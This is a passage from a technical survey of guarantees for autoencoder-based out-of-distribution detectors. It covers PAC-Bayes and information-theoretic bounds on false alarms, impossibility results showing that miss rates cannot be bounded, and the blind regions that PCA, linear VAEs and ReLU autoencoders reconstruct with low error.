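| λΔ²/(8n) | How much the loss can vary from one input to another | 0.89 |
| (1/λ) log(1/δ) | The cost of higher confidence | below 0.001 |

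The largest term comes from the last step of the proof. Standard PAC-Bayes arguments bound the error of reconstructing a new x from the code of a sample input x_i, but a real VAE encodes x itself. Switching from the code of x_i to the code of x changes the expected loss by at most L_enc·L_dec·‖x − x_i‖, where ‖x − x_i‖ is at most Δ. This term does not shrink as n grows.

The premises are demanding. The inputs must be independent draws, and Pinosky and Murphey (2024), in *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models*, point out that a robot collecting its own training data violates this because it cannot jump from place to place. The Lipschitz constants must be finite, and to compute the bound, the builder has to estimate them or enforce them during training. The inputs must also lie in a bounded space. Mbacke and colleagues have a version that replaces this last premise with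 the assumption that the data are a smooth transformation of a low-dimensional Gaussian. In that version, Δ is replaced by a quantity that depends on the transformation's Lipschitz constant, which is usually unknown for real data.

The theorem holds for all encoders at once, but only for a single decoder chosen independently of the sample. Training fits the encoder and decoder together, so the detector's builder has to compute the bound on data not used in training.

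### From the mean to the false-alarm rate

Markov's inequality turns a bound on the mean into a bound on the FPR. If more than a fraction p of familiar inputs scored above t, those inputs alone would push the mean above p·t. So if the mean score is at most m,

FPR(t) ≤ m / t

Suppose a theorem guarantees a mean loss of at most 0.02. At a threshold of 0.1, the FPR is then at most 20%. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% requires a threshold of 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, twenty times the bound on the mean. If the bound on the mean holds with probability 1 − δ, the resulting FPR bound is a PAC guarantee. It holds for every threshold simultaneously, so the engineer may choose the threshold after looking at the data.

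The detector's score has to match the loss in the theorem, which averages over random codes. Scoring x by its average error over many random codes meets this requirement. If the detector decodes only the mean code, m must increase by L_dec times the typical distance between a random code and the mean code.

The mean alone does not give a tighter bound on the FPR than m/t. If 80% of familiar inputs had zero error and 20% had an error just above 0.1, the mean would be just over 0.02 and the FPR at t = 0.1 would be 20%. Real scores are usually less extreme. If they followed an exponential distribution with mean 0.02, a threshold of 0.06 would be enough to give an FPR of 5%.

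A bound on the variance would recover most of this difference. If the mean is at most m and the standard deviation at most σ, Cantelli's inequality gives, for t > m,

FPR(t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (t − m)²)

With m = 0.02 and σ = 0.01, the FPR at t = 0.1 is at most about 1.5% instead of 20%, and a threshold of about 0.064 guarantees an FPR of at most 5%. But the theorem above does not bound the variance, and a sample estimate of σ would need a separate proof.

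A bound on the mean *squared* error is a compromise. Applying Markov's inequality to s² gives FPR(t) ≤ E[s²]/t². The same mean and standard deviation give a mean square of 0.0005, so a threshold of 0.1 guarantees an FPR of at most 5%.

### The same held-out data, used for calibration

In the two-cluster experiment, any two points are at most about 2.67 apart. Mbacke and colleagues measured test losses between 0.11 and 0.36, depending on λ, but their bound was never below 13.5. Guaranteeing an FPR of at most 5% by Markov's inequality would then require a threshold of about 270, a hundred times the width of the data. On a second dataset, a noisy circle 3.8 across, the bound was never below 19.6.

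Smaller Lipschitz constants would not fix this. Let L = L_enc·L_dec, and let a be the average distance between two familiar inputs. If L is at least 1, the third term is at least a. If L is below 1, the VAE's reconstructions of two inputs are at most L times as far apart as the inputs, so the two reconstruction errors add up to at least (1 − L) times the distance between the inputs. The average error is then at least (1 − L)a/2, and adding the third term gives at least (1 + L)a/2. For a large sample, the bound therefore cannot fall below about a/2, however good the VAE is. A model that returned the same well-chosen familiar image for every input would have a mean error of a or less. Applying Markov's inequality to the bound gives a threshold of at least 10a for an FPR of 5%.

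Much of this looseness is avoidable, because the builder needs held-out data anyway. The encoder and decoder are fixed by the time that data is used, so a guarantee for every possible encoder is no longer useful. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of a fixed score from its average on held-out data, without Lipschitz constants. For the VAE with a validation loss of 0.11, applying the inequality to the same 20,000 points gives an upper bound of about 0.134 on the mean loss with 95% confidence, provided that errors cannot exceed Δ, which the theorem's proof also assumes.

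Even this far better bound on the mean gives a poor threshold. With a mean of at most 0.134, Markov's inequality guarantees an FPR of at most 5% at a threshold of 2.68, which is slightly more than the width of the data. Calibrating on the same 20,000 points puts the threshold near the actual 95th percentile of the scores. The resulting FPR would average 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Calibration is therefore the better choice when held-out data are available.

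### When no data can be held out

An earlier result applies PAC-Bayes to the network's weights instead of its codes. Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, treat the weights as random, drawn from a Gaussian centred on the trained values. They need no Lipschitz constants, but they do need a loss between 0 and 1, so they limit how confident the decoder can be about each pixel and rescale the resulting loss. One of the standard bounds they build on, due to McAllester, is

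expected loss ≤ training loss + √((KL(Q ‖ Π) + log(2√n/δ)) / (2n))

Here Q is the distribution over trained weights, Π is a prior over weights that does not depend on the n inputs, and both losses are averages over Q. The bound holds simultaneously for every Q, including one fitted to those same n inputs, so a builder can train on all the data and still get a guarantee.

The bound holds for any loss between 0 and 1, including one that is 1 if s(x) > t, when the detector raises an alarm, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this loss is the FPR averaged over the random weights, so Markov's inequality is not needed. The threshold t must be fixed in advance or chosen from a limited list, which loosens the bound slightly.

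The KL term is hard to keep small. With 60,000 training images and δ = 5%, the KL divergence must be at most about 290 for the bound to exceed the training false-alarm rate by no more than 5 percentage points. Suppose that Q and Π are both Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight, the value that usually worked best in the experiments. Training a network with a million weights could then move each weight only about 0.00024 (root mean square) from the centre of the prior, much less than ordinary training does.

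Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues found that their bounds were vacuous for VAEs trained in the usual way on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Omniglot (handwritten characters from many alphabets). The bounds became reasonably tight when they first trained an ordinary VAE to supply the centre of the prior, then trained a VAE to minimise the bound itself. To keep the prior independent of the data used to compute the bound, a builder can train the first network on one part of the data, compute the bound on the rest, and still train the final network on all the data.

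Reducing the weight of the KL term during training improved reconstruction but made the bounds vacuous again, so a tight guarantee tends to come with somewhat worse reconstruction. The guarantee applies to a network with random noise in its weights, although there is also a version for a single noisy draw. These limitations may still be acceptable to a builder who needs every image for training and cannot do the repeated training runs that cross-conformal methods require.

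Simpler models make the problem easier. In *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Multivariate Linear Regression and Linear Autoencoders*, Guo, Jin and colleagues (2025) study recommender systems in which the whole autoencoder is one matrix that predicts a user's choices from their other choices. For Gaussian distributions over the matrix entries, they derive a formula for the one that makes the bound tightest, and the bound is tight on real datasets. A VAE with several nonlinear layers has no such formula.

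### The information-theoretic bounds of 2025

Two papers from 2025 replace the distance from a prior with measures of how much information the trained model contains about its training data. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs*, Futami and Fujisawa (2025) object that Mbacke and colleagues' theorem treats the decoder as untrained. They allow the encoder and decoder to be trained together, and bound the gap between training loss and expected test loss for vector-quantised VAEs (VQ-VAEs), in which each code is an entry from a finite, learned codebook.

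For squared error, their main bound on the gap has the form

3Δ²·√(I/n) + Δ²/√n

where I measures how much the encoder, the codebook and the selected codes reveal about which inputs were in the training set. The bound requires no Lipschitz constants and does not depend on the decoder's complexity. In an experiment on MNIST, adding a block of about 74,000 parameters to the decoder barely changed the gap. If the encoder is suitably regularised, I/n goes to zero as n grows, and so does the whole bound.

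This removes the constant term that made the earlier bound useless, but it still does not give a usable threshold. Futami and Fujisawa acknowledge that the information term is hard to compute. Even if it were zero and the VAE reconstructed its training data perfectly, the last term would remain. With n = 60,000, that term and Markov's inequality for squared errors give a threshold of 0.29Δ for a 5% FPR. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, this is a root-mean-square error of 0.29 per pixel. The guarantee is also marginal, because it averages over training sets.

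Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, account for how well both the encoder and the decoder generalise. They also replace the assumption of bounded data with a weaker one, that large losses are about as rare as under a Gaussian. However, they bound the distance between the distributions of real data and of data that the VAE generates from random codes. A VAE could generate a realistic range of images and still encode a particular new image badly, so this result implies no bound on the FPR.

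### Why the miss rate stays open

In all of these theorems, the expectations over inputs and the samples are both based on P_in. The theorems do not involve P_out, so, like calibration, they do not bound the miss rate.

A lower reconstruction loss does not necessarily make the detector better, because a network that copies every input has a mean loss of zero but misses every OOD input. The Lipschitz premise does not bound misses either, because it only limits how fast errors can grow, and a bound on misses requires showing that errors on unfamiliar inputs are large.

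The loose thresholds make misses more likely. In the exponential example, raising t from 0.06 to 0.4 to guarantee the false-alarm rate with Markov's inequality adds every input with an error between those values to the blind set. If most inputs from P_out have errors in that range, the detector goes from catching most of them to missing most of them.

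## Why missed detections cannot be bounded for every unfamiliar distribution

Familiar data can pin down a detector's false-alarm rate as precisely as its builder likes, but no amount of familiar data limits its miss rate. The argument takes four steps:

1. Any detector with an FPR below 100% accepts some inputs, so its blind set B_t is not empty.
2. A bound on misses for every unfamiliar distribution has to hold whatever P_out is.
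3. Some P_out puts all its probability inside B_t.
4. For that P_out, the miss rate is 100%.

This argument holds for any architecture, training set and threshold. A better VAE may have a smaller blind set, but every detector has one unless it flags all inputs.

A distribution inside B_t can be unfamiliar even though B_t contains most familiar inputs. The condition s(x) ≤ t constrains a single number, and it usually also admits inputs that P_in never produces. Autoencoders reconstruct some entire datasets of such inputs well. To obtain a bound, the builder must give up step 2 and specify which unfamiliar distributions the bound should cover.

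### How different P_out has to be

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set:

TV(P_in, P_out) = max over sets A of |P_in(A) − P_out(A)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 if some set has all the probability of one and none of the other. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum.) For any detector with blind set B_t,

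FPR + FNR = 1 − P_in(B_t) + P_out(B_t) ≥ 1 − TV(P_in, P_out)

because P_in(B_t) − P_out(B_t) is one of the differences over which TV takes the maximum. The inequality holds even for a builder who knows both distributions exactly. Such a builder could reach the limit by accepting the inputs that are more probable under P_in than under P_out.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses the same limit in another form. If a fraction π of inputs is OOD, every detector's error probability is at least the integral of min{(1 − π)p_in, π·p_out}, which equals (1 − TV)/2 when π = ½.

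A detector must therefore miss many inputs when the shift is mild. If nine in ten inputs from P_out look exactly like familiar ones and one in ten shows something new, then TV is at most 0.1, and a detector with an FPR of 5% must miss at least 85% of P_out. Most of those misses are harmless, but they still count toward the miss rate.

A detector that reduces each input to one score can do no better than the best detector that uses the whole input. It can only accept sets of the form "all x whose score lies in S", and the maximum over these sets cannot exceed the maximum over all sets. In the earlier worked case, u was Gaussian with mean 0 for ID inputs and 3 for OOD inputs, and the score was |u|. The minimum sum of the two error rates is 13.4% for a detector with access to u and 18.6% for one that uses only |u|. The threshold of 1.96 gave about 20%. With an OOD mean of 1, these figures are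 62%, 79% and 88%.

### A score can lose everything

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, give an example in which the score loses all the information that distinguishes P_out from P_in. P_in is a standard Gaussian in the plane, and the score is the exact log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. They construct P_out by moving each point onto the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ without changing that distance. A familiar point lands on the diagonal with probability zero, so the TV between P_in and P_out is 1, and the rule "flag everything on the diagonal" would make no errors. But the scores have the same distribution under P_out as under P_in, so a detector that uses this score with an FPR of 5% misses 95% of the OOD points.

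They prove that almost every score has this weakness. The proof requires only a range of scores, attained by familiar inputs, in which each score is shared by different inputs. One can then construct a P_out that keeps the distribution of scores but changes the relative frequencies of inputs with the same score. The detection rate equals the FPR at every threshold, so the AUROC is 0.5. The result covers VAE detectors because many different images have the same reconstruction error. It also answers a possible objection to the four-step argument, which fixed the threshold before choosing P_out, by showing that changing the threshold would not help.

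More elaborate scores have the same limitation. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use a normalising flow, an invertible network that maps familiar images to vectors of Gaussian noise. They flag an image if the entries of its vector do not look Gaussian or are correlated. As with a VAE, calibration on familiar data controls the FPR regardless of how well the flow is trained, but images from an unfamiliar distribution can pass both tests if their vectors differ from Gaussian noise in a way that neither test checks.

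A better model of P_in does not always reduce misses. When P_out is known, thresholding the ratio p_in/p_out gives the lowest FNR at each FPR, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, so the best score depends on P_out. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a trained image generator as the true P_in, so that they could compute its density exactly. They then trained a cruder model on 40,000 of the generator's samples. With photographs of celebrities as the out-of-distribution data, the cruder model had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the exact density.

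### What a learner can get from familiar data

Perhaps no fixed detector works for every P_out, but a learning algorithm could adapt its detector to P_in. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study this with the tools of PAC theory. Their algorithm receives n samples from P_in and picks a detector h from a fixed class H. Leaving aside the sorting of familiar inputs into classes, which they also treat, its risk is

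R(h) = (1 − π)·FPR + π·FNR

OOD detection is *learnable* for a collection of pairs (P_in, P_out) if there is a single algorithm whose expected risk, for every pair, is at most ε(n) above the lowest risk in H, where ε(n) goes to zero as n grows. The fraction π is unknown and can take any value.

If the collection contains all pairs, detection is not learnable for any class with at least two different detectors, because familiar samples carry no information about π. The best detector has the lowest FPR when π is near 0 and the lowest FNR when π is near 1. An algorithm that sees only familiar data has to return the same detector in both cases, so it can succeed only if a single detector achieves both minima. When P_in and P_out overlap, the total variation bound can rule this out. For example, if the class includes one detector that never raises an alarm and another that always does, the minimum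 FPR and the minimum FNR are both zero, but no single detector can achieve both.

Fang and colleagues then require the distributions to have disjoint *supports*, which are roughly the regions where they can produce inputs. Detection is still not learnable for many classes of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. For detectors built from fully connected networks, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images satisfy this condition, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for the AUROC and conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

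Garov and Chaudhuri drop the restriction to a fixed class and still get an impossibility result for disjoint supports. In the first case, P_in is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The second case leaves a tiny gap around some point y, moves the missing probability to the point 3, and has P_out produce only y. If the gap is much narrower than 1/n, a learner's n samples will almost never reveal it, so the learner treats y the same way in both cases. To keep its miss rate below m in the second case, it must flag y with probability at least 1 − m. Since y could be anywhere in the interval, the learner has to flag a share 1 − m of the interval on average, and in the first case all of those flags are false alarms.

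The worst-case FPR and FNR therefore add up to about 1 or more, which is no better than tossing a coin. No learner can keep its risk below π(1 − π) on all pairs with disjoint supports, while a detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of π. If one input in a thousand is OOD, these values are 0.0999% and 0.1%, so in the worst case a detector offers almost no benefit. The example also refutes a conjecture from an earlier paper by Fang and colleagues, because a class of VC dimension 1 contains an error-free detector for every pair in it.

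### Assumptions that restore learnability

With stronger assumptions, the answer can depend on whether the builder needs to know the sample size in advance. Detection is *uniformly* learnable if the allowed risk ε and failure probability δ determine a number of samples that is enough for every pair in the collection. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the algorithm always stops eventually and then meets the same guarantee, but the number of samples it needs can depend on P_in without any common limit. A builder with a fixed dataset may then find that it is too small, with no way to have known beforehand. Garov and Chaudhuri's results are:

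| Assumption | Learnable if the sample size may depend on P_in? | Learnable with a sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
| Disjoint supports, and P_in or P_out has a smooth density | Yes | Only if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
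| Disjoint supports, and the familiar region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| The same, and P_in has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

A density is "smooth" here if it is Hölder continuous, meaning that it differs between two points x and y by at most C‖x − y‖^γ for known constants C and γ. If P_out has a smooth density, that density is zero throughout the familiar region and can rise only gradually outside it, so small balls around familiar samples have very little probability under P_out. If P_in has a smooth density, the learner instead accepts places where familiar samples are dense, because the density of P_in must be low near any unfamiliar input.

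A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the in-distribution region is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of its samples, the smallest convex region that contains them all, and never miss an OOD input. But it may raise many false alarms. If P_in spreads 99% of its probability along the edge of a disc, the hull of any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the FPR is at least 99%. This cannot happen if P_in has a density, because the edge then has probability zero. Even then, P_in can concentrate in an arbitrarily thin band along the edge, so no sample size is enough for all cases.

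### The learner for a gap

If every OOD input is more than τ away from every familiar one, an input within τ of a training sample cannot be OOD. Garov and Chaudhuri's learner is a nearest-neighbour detector with threshold τ, so it accepts exactly these inputs. Even with a single training sample, it misses no OOD inputs from any P_out that satisfies this separation condition. More training samples only reduce false alarms.

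To count how many it needs, suppose that the familiar region is at most R wide and lies in d dimensions. Cover it with M cubes of side τ/√d, which takes fewer than (2√d·R/τ)^d of them. The diagonal of each cube is τ, so one sample in a cube makes the learner accept the whole cube. Cubes with a probability below ε/M can be ignored, because together they add at most ε to the FPR. The chance that n samples all miss a given larger cube is at most e^(−εn/M), and there are at most M such cubes, so

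n = (M/ε)·ln(M/δ)

samples keep the FPR below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (The paper prints ln(M/ε), but its own argument requires δ.) With R = 10τ and ε = δ = 5%, this gives about 155,000 samples in two dimensions, 11 million in three and 10^21 in ten. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit it gives about 10^2160.

No learner can avoid this exponential growth. A ball of width R contains at least (R/2τ)^d points that are all more than τ apart, and any of these points missing from the sample could be familiar or unfamiliar. In ten dimensions with R = 10τ, that is nearly 10 million points. By Garov and Chaudhuri's "no free lunch" theorem, a learner with 3 million samples then has an expected risk of at least 25% on some pair with π = ½.

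These are worst cases over P_in as well. Real familiar data may lie near a low-dimensional surface and occupy far fewer cubes. The builder can also skip the formula and measure the nearest-neighbour detector's FPR on held-out familiar inputs, but cannot use familiar data to check the gap.

The gap is doubtful in pixel space, since shifting a photograph slightly can change more pixels than adding a small, dangerous object to it. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a gap may instead appear among the features of a suitably trained network. Even a gap in the inputs would not by itself bound a VAE's missed detections, because the VAE may accurately reconstruct inputs that are far from any familiar one. Ruling that out requires further conditions on the network.

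### Density models and the choice of coordinates

A VAE is also a density model, and two papers from 2021 disagree about whether a perfect density model would detect OOD inputs. Both address the observation that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the principle that, given unlimited data and model capacity, whether an input is judged anomalous should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it. For example, converting a recording to another file format without loss should not make it more or less anomalous. Density violates this principle. Suppose that x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so values near 0 look the most unusual. If the same data are described by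 z = x⁴, the density of z is 1/(2x²), so values near 1 look the most unusual.

They prove that, under mild conditions, any continuous score that stays above some positive number equals the density in some choice of coordinates. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal point while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the change of coordinates multiplies both by the same factor, but the second density has to be an explicit guess about the anomalies.

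Zhang and colleagues object that an input outside the support of P_in stays outside it in any coordinates. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, not house numbers, so a perfect model of it should give SVHN images a density of zero. They blame the failures on imperfect models and show that a small imperfection is enough. Suppose that P_in is uniform over a million inputs and P_out over 10,000 others. A model that wrongly moves 1% of its probability to the second group gives every OOD input a higher probability than any familiar one, but its average log-likelihood on familiar data falls by only 0.01. So even if the supports are disjoint, a nearly perfect fit to familiar data does not bound the miss rate.

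Le Lan and Dinh point out that the slightest Gaussian noise makes every pair of image distributions overlap. This overlap matters less than it seems, because slight noise barely changes the total variation distance between the distributions. Two Gaussians whose means are ten standard deviations apart overlap everywhere, yet a detector that knows both can keep the sum of its error rates below one in a million. Total variation distance also stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates. The obstacle is that computing this distance, or building a detector that attains the limit it sets on error rates, requires P_out.

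### Whether the coordinate argument covers reconstruction error

Reconstruction error depends on coordinates too, because it is a distance. Suppose a VAE reconstructs a dark pixel's brightness of 0.01 as 0.02, and a bright pixel's 0.80 as 0.90. On this scale, the bright pixel's error is ten times the dark one's. On a logarithmic scale, which is closer to how people perceive brightness, the dark pixel's error is about six times the bright one's.

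If the network is fixed, though, changing coordinates can alter the ranking of inputs by reconstruction error less than their ranking by density. An exact reconstruction has zero error in any coordinates. If the new coordinates stretch every distance by a factor between a and b, they can reverse the order of two inputs only if the original errors differ by a factor of at most b/a. The ratio of two densities can change by a factor of up to (b/a)^d, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so this factor is more than 10^127 even when b/a is 1.1.

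Retraining an autoencoder after a change of units can change which anomalies it misses. Suppose a linear autoencoder has a single-number code and is trained on two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 2 and 1. It minimises squared error by keeping the first feature, so only unusual values of the second raise its score. If the second feature is instead recorded in units a tenth as large, its standard deviation becomes 10. The retrained autoencoder then keeps the second feature, and only unusual values of the first raise its score. Conformal calibration gives both detectors the same bound on false alarms, but each misses anomalies that the other can detect.

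Le Lan and Dinh's principle implies that reconstruction error is no more neutral than density. Anyone who chooses a distance assumes that dangerous inputs will be far from their reconstructions under that distance. Le Lan and Dinh note that Euclidean distance rarely matches differences in meaning.

### If unfamiliar inputs are not worst cases

All these impossibility results assume an adversary who can choose P_out after seeing how the detector works. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that benchmarks have no such adversary, and suggest studying average-case risk instead. Their objection is reasonable for accidents such as fog or a broken sensor, but much less so for deliberate attacks.

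The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary OOD data are easy to detect. Detectors do well on many benchmarks, but the ImageNet test set of mislabelled photographs described earlier produced several times as many misses as its predecessor. Results can also depend on choices that seem trivial, such as how images are resized. Bomatter and colleagues report that Heng and co-workers' detector separated CIFAR-10 images from celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the smaller images were enlarged to match the larger ones, but 0.502 when the larger images were shrunk instead.

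To use "not a worst case" in a proof, the builder has to turn it into a statement about P_out. One option is to list the kinds of unfamiliar input that might occur, P_1, P_2 and so on, with a probability w_i for each. The average miss rate is then

Σ w_i·P_i(B_t) = P̄(B_t), where P̄ = Σ w_i·P_i

The miss rate averaged over unfamiliar distributions equals the miss rate for a single distribution, their mixture P̄. An average-case guarantee therefore requires knowing P̄ or having samples from it, and it allows a 100% miss rate for any kind of input that is rare enough in the mixture.

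Fang and colleagues identify a condition that does not require weights. It applies when the inputs are bounded and only finitely many distributions P_in are possible. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each P_in and any tolerance, one detector in the class comes within that tolerance of the lowest FPR and, for every P_out under consideration, of the lowest FNR. The builder still has to specify which P_out to consider.

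A weaker premise limits how concentrated P_out can be. Choose a broad reference distribution ν from which samples are available, and assume that P_out gives no set more than K times the probability that ν gives it. Then

FNR ≤ K·ν(B_t)

If the detector flags all of 10,000 independent samples from ν, then ν(B_t) is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. The miss rate is then at most 3% if K = 100, but the bound exceeds 100% and is useless if K = 10,000. Using random pixel noise as ν would be convenient but would make K extremely large, because real photographs occupy a tiny fraction of all possible images.

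## Unfamiliar inputs that autoencoders reconstruct well

The impossibility proofs assume only that the blind set contains some unfamiliar input. In trained autoencoders this set is often large, and its shape is partly predictable. The network usually still reconstructs inputs that continue the patterns of the training data, even when they lie far from that data, so unfamiliar inputs can fall in the blind set without an adversary choosing them.

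### Zero error at any distance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the d directions along which the data vary most and reconstructs each input from its position along those directions alone. Let the columns of a matrix V be these directions, written as perpendicular vectors of length 1. If the data are centred at zero, the reconstruction of x is VVᵀx. Following work by Bourlard and Kamp from 1988, Bouman and Heskes prove that PCA reconstructs some points perfectly however far they are from the data. In outline:

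1. Take any point a = Vc, where c is a list of d numbers.
2. The columns of V are perpendicular and have length 1, so VᵀV is the identity matrix.
3. The reconstruction of a is VVᵀVc = Vc = a, so s(a) = 0.
4. The point a lies as far from the origin as c is long, and c can have any length. A long enough c puts a farther than any chosen distance from every training point.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because no familiar input can score below zero.

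The proof also applies to a linear autoencoder, whose encoder and decoder are each a single linear layer. At the best fit, the product of the two layers is the same matrix VVᵀ. The blind set contains every input within distance t of the subspace spanned by the columns of V, and it is unbounded along that subspace.

Most modern autoencoders use nonlinear units, typically the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Bouman and Heskes give an example in which all the data lie on the diagonal of a plane, at points (α, α). A network with a single hidden ReLU unit reconstructs them perfectly if its bias keeps the unit's output positive for all of them. The unit's output also stays positive farther out along the diagonal, so (1000, 1000) has zero error even if no training point was near it. In the opposite direction, the unit's output eventually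 falls to zero and the error grows.

Larger ReLU networks behave similarly. Along any straight line away from the data, every unit eventually stays on or off, and from there the network is linear. Each step of length 1 in a direction u then changes the reconstruction by a fixed vector b, so the error grows by about ‖u − b‖ per step. The error doesn't grow if b equals u, and if b and u differ by 1%, an input can go roughly 100 times the threshold distance before the detector flags it.

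Bouman and Heskes looked for such regions in small autoencoders trained on two-dimensional data. With ReLU units and a single cluster, they found an area well outside the cluster where the error was lower than in much of the cluster. With two clusters, they found a low-error area between them. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly removed the distant regions, but a band between the two clusters still had lower errors than many familiar points.

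They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers, which makes it implausible that the network had learned to copy its input. To search for unfamiliar images that it reconstructs well, they decoded a grid of codes into images and ran each image through the autoencoder again. One image resembled none of the three digits but had a loss of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had a loss of 8.47. (Pixels range from 0 to 1, so these figures must be sums over pixels.) A second autoencoder, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with a loss of 0.022, while every training image had a loss of at least 1.61. For either autoencoder, any loss threshold that accepts even one training image also accepts the unfamiliar image.

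The search constructed these images deliberately, so they are evidence that the blind set contains non-digits, but not of how often real inputs fall into it. Some low-error regions were harmless, such as one containing 1s drawn at an unusual slant. The results depended on the choice of digits and the random seed, and in some runs a low-error region vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching every trained autoencoder for blind spots, using gradient-based optimisation when the code is too large for a grid. Finding none is reassuring but does not bound the detector's error rate.

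### What changes for a linear VAE

A VAE's encoder and decoder never match exactly, and we can calculate the mismatch when both are linear. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) prove in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse* that the best linear VAE is equivalent to *probabilistic PCA*. This model generates data as a linear function of a Gaussian code, plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction.

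Let U contain the principal directions that the model keeps, and let the diagonal matrix Λ contain the variances of the data along them. For data centred at zero, the optimal decoder and encoder are

g(z) = Wz, with W = U(Λ − σ²I)^{1/2}

f(x) = Λ⁻¹Wᵀx

where f(x) is the mean of the encoder's distribution over codes. Multiplying them gives the reconstruction

g(f(x)) = U(I − σ²Λ⁻¹)Uᵀx

Along a kept direction with variance λ, the VAE therefore reproduces a fraction 1 − σ²/λ of any displacement and leaves the remaining σ²/λ as error. Along the discarded directions, all of the displacement remains as error. *Hidden Talents of the Variational Autoencoder* (2017) describes the other extreme, where the variance of the code is forced to zero. The linear VAE then learns plain PCA, and the error along the kept directions disappears.

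Suppose that familiar inputs are Gaussian in two dimensions, with variance 100 along the main axis and 1 across it, and that the code is a single number. The best-fitting σ² is the average variance of the discarded directions, here 1. The VAE leaves 1% of any displacement along the main axis as error, so

s(x) = √((0.01·x₁)² + x₂²)

and an FPR of 5% requires a threshold of about 1.96. If unfamiliar inputs are shifted by 4 off the axis, the detector misses only about 2% of them. A point on the axis, however, escapes until 0.01·x₁ reaches 1.96, at a distance of 196 or 19.6 standard deviations. If *all* inputs moved ten standard deviations along the axis, the alarm rate would rise only from 5% to about 9%.

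This blind set is an ellipse, so it is bounded, unlike PCA's. Its area is about 6.4 times that of the smallest region that holds 95% of familiar inputs. Along a kept direction, it extends t√λ/σ² standard deviations from the centre, so the detector is least sensitive in the directions where familiar inputs vary most, even when distance is measured in standard deviations.

Fixing σ² at a higher value shrinks the blind set along the axis. Multiplying the KL term by a factor β, as in a β-VAE, has the same effect, because β replaces σ² in these formulas when the decoder's variance is 1. In each row below, the threshold gives an FPR of 5%.

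| σ² (or β) | Share of an on-axis displacement left as error | Threshold | Farthest unflagged point on the axis | Miss rate for a shift of 4 off the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.96 | 196 | 2% |
| 25 | 25% | 5.0 | 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 100% | 19.6 | 19.6 | 94% |

In the last row the code carries no information, and the VAE reconstructs every input as the mean. A higher σ² makes the detector more sensitive to shifts along the axis, but it also raises the reconstruction errors on familiar inputs. This raises the threshold and makes shifts off the axis harder to detect. The best σ² therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

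### Learned ranges that are too broad or too narrow

Familiar data often come in several kinds, such as different digits. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, analyse this case with a geometric theory they call Pursuit of Subspaces. They approximate each kind of familiar input locally by a flat subspace and distinguish three sets:

- The *union* contains every point that lies in at least one of the subspaces.
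- The *join* is the smallest flat subspace that contains all of them.
- The *meet* contains only the points that they all share.

For two lines that cross in three-dimensional space, the union is the cross they form, the join is the plane that contains both, and the meet is the point where they cross.

An autoencoder can output only points in the range of its decoder. If a linear autoencoder reproduces two lines in a plane, its decoder's range must include the entire plane, because the range of a linear map contains all sums of its members. Points in the plane that are on neither line therefore have zero error. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure *join blindness*, and the term covers the low-error areas that Bouman and Heskes found between clusters. Only a nonlinear network can avoid this failure, but it can also learn too broad a range, because training on familiar inputs doesn't penalise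 good reconstruction elsewhere.

A network with too little capacity has the opposite problem, reconstructing familiar inputs poorly. Suppose there are M equally common kinds of familiar input. A direction specific to one kind contributes only 1/M of its variance to the pooled data, while a shared direction contributes all of it. A narrow linear autoencoder therefore tends to keep the shared directions and drop the specific ones. The resulting errors on familiar inputs cause false alarms at a fixed threshold. Conformal calibration would prevent these by raising the threshold, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

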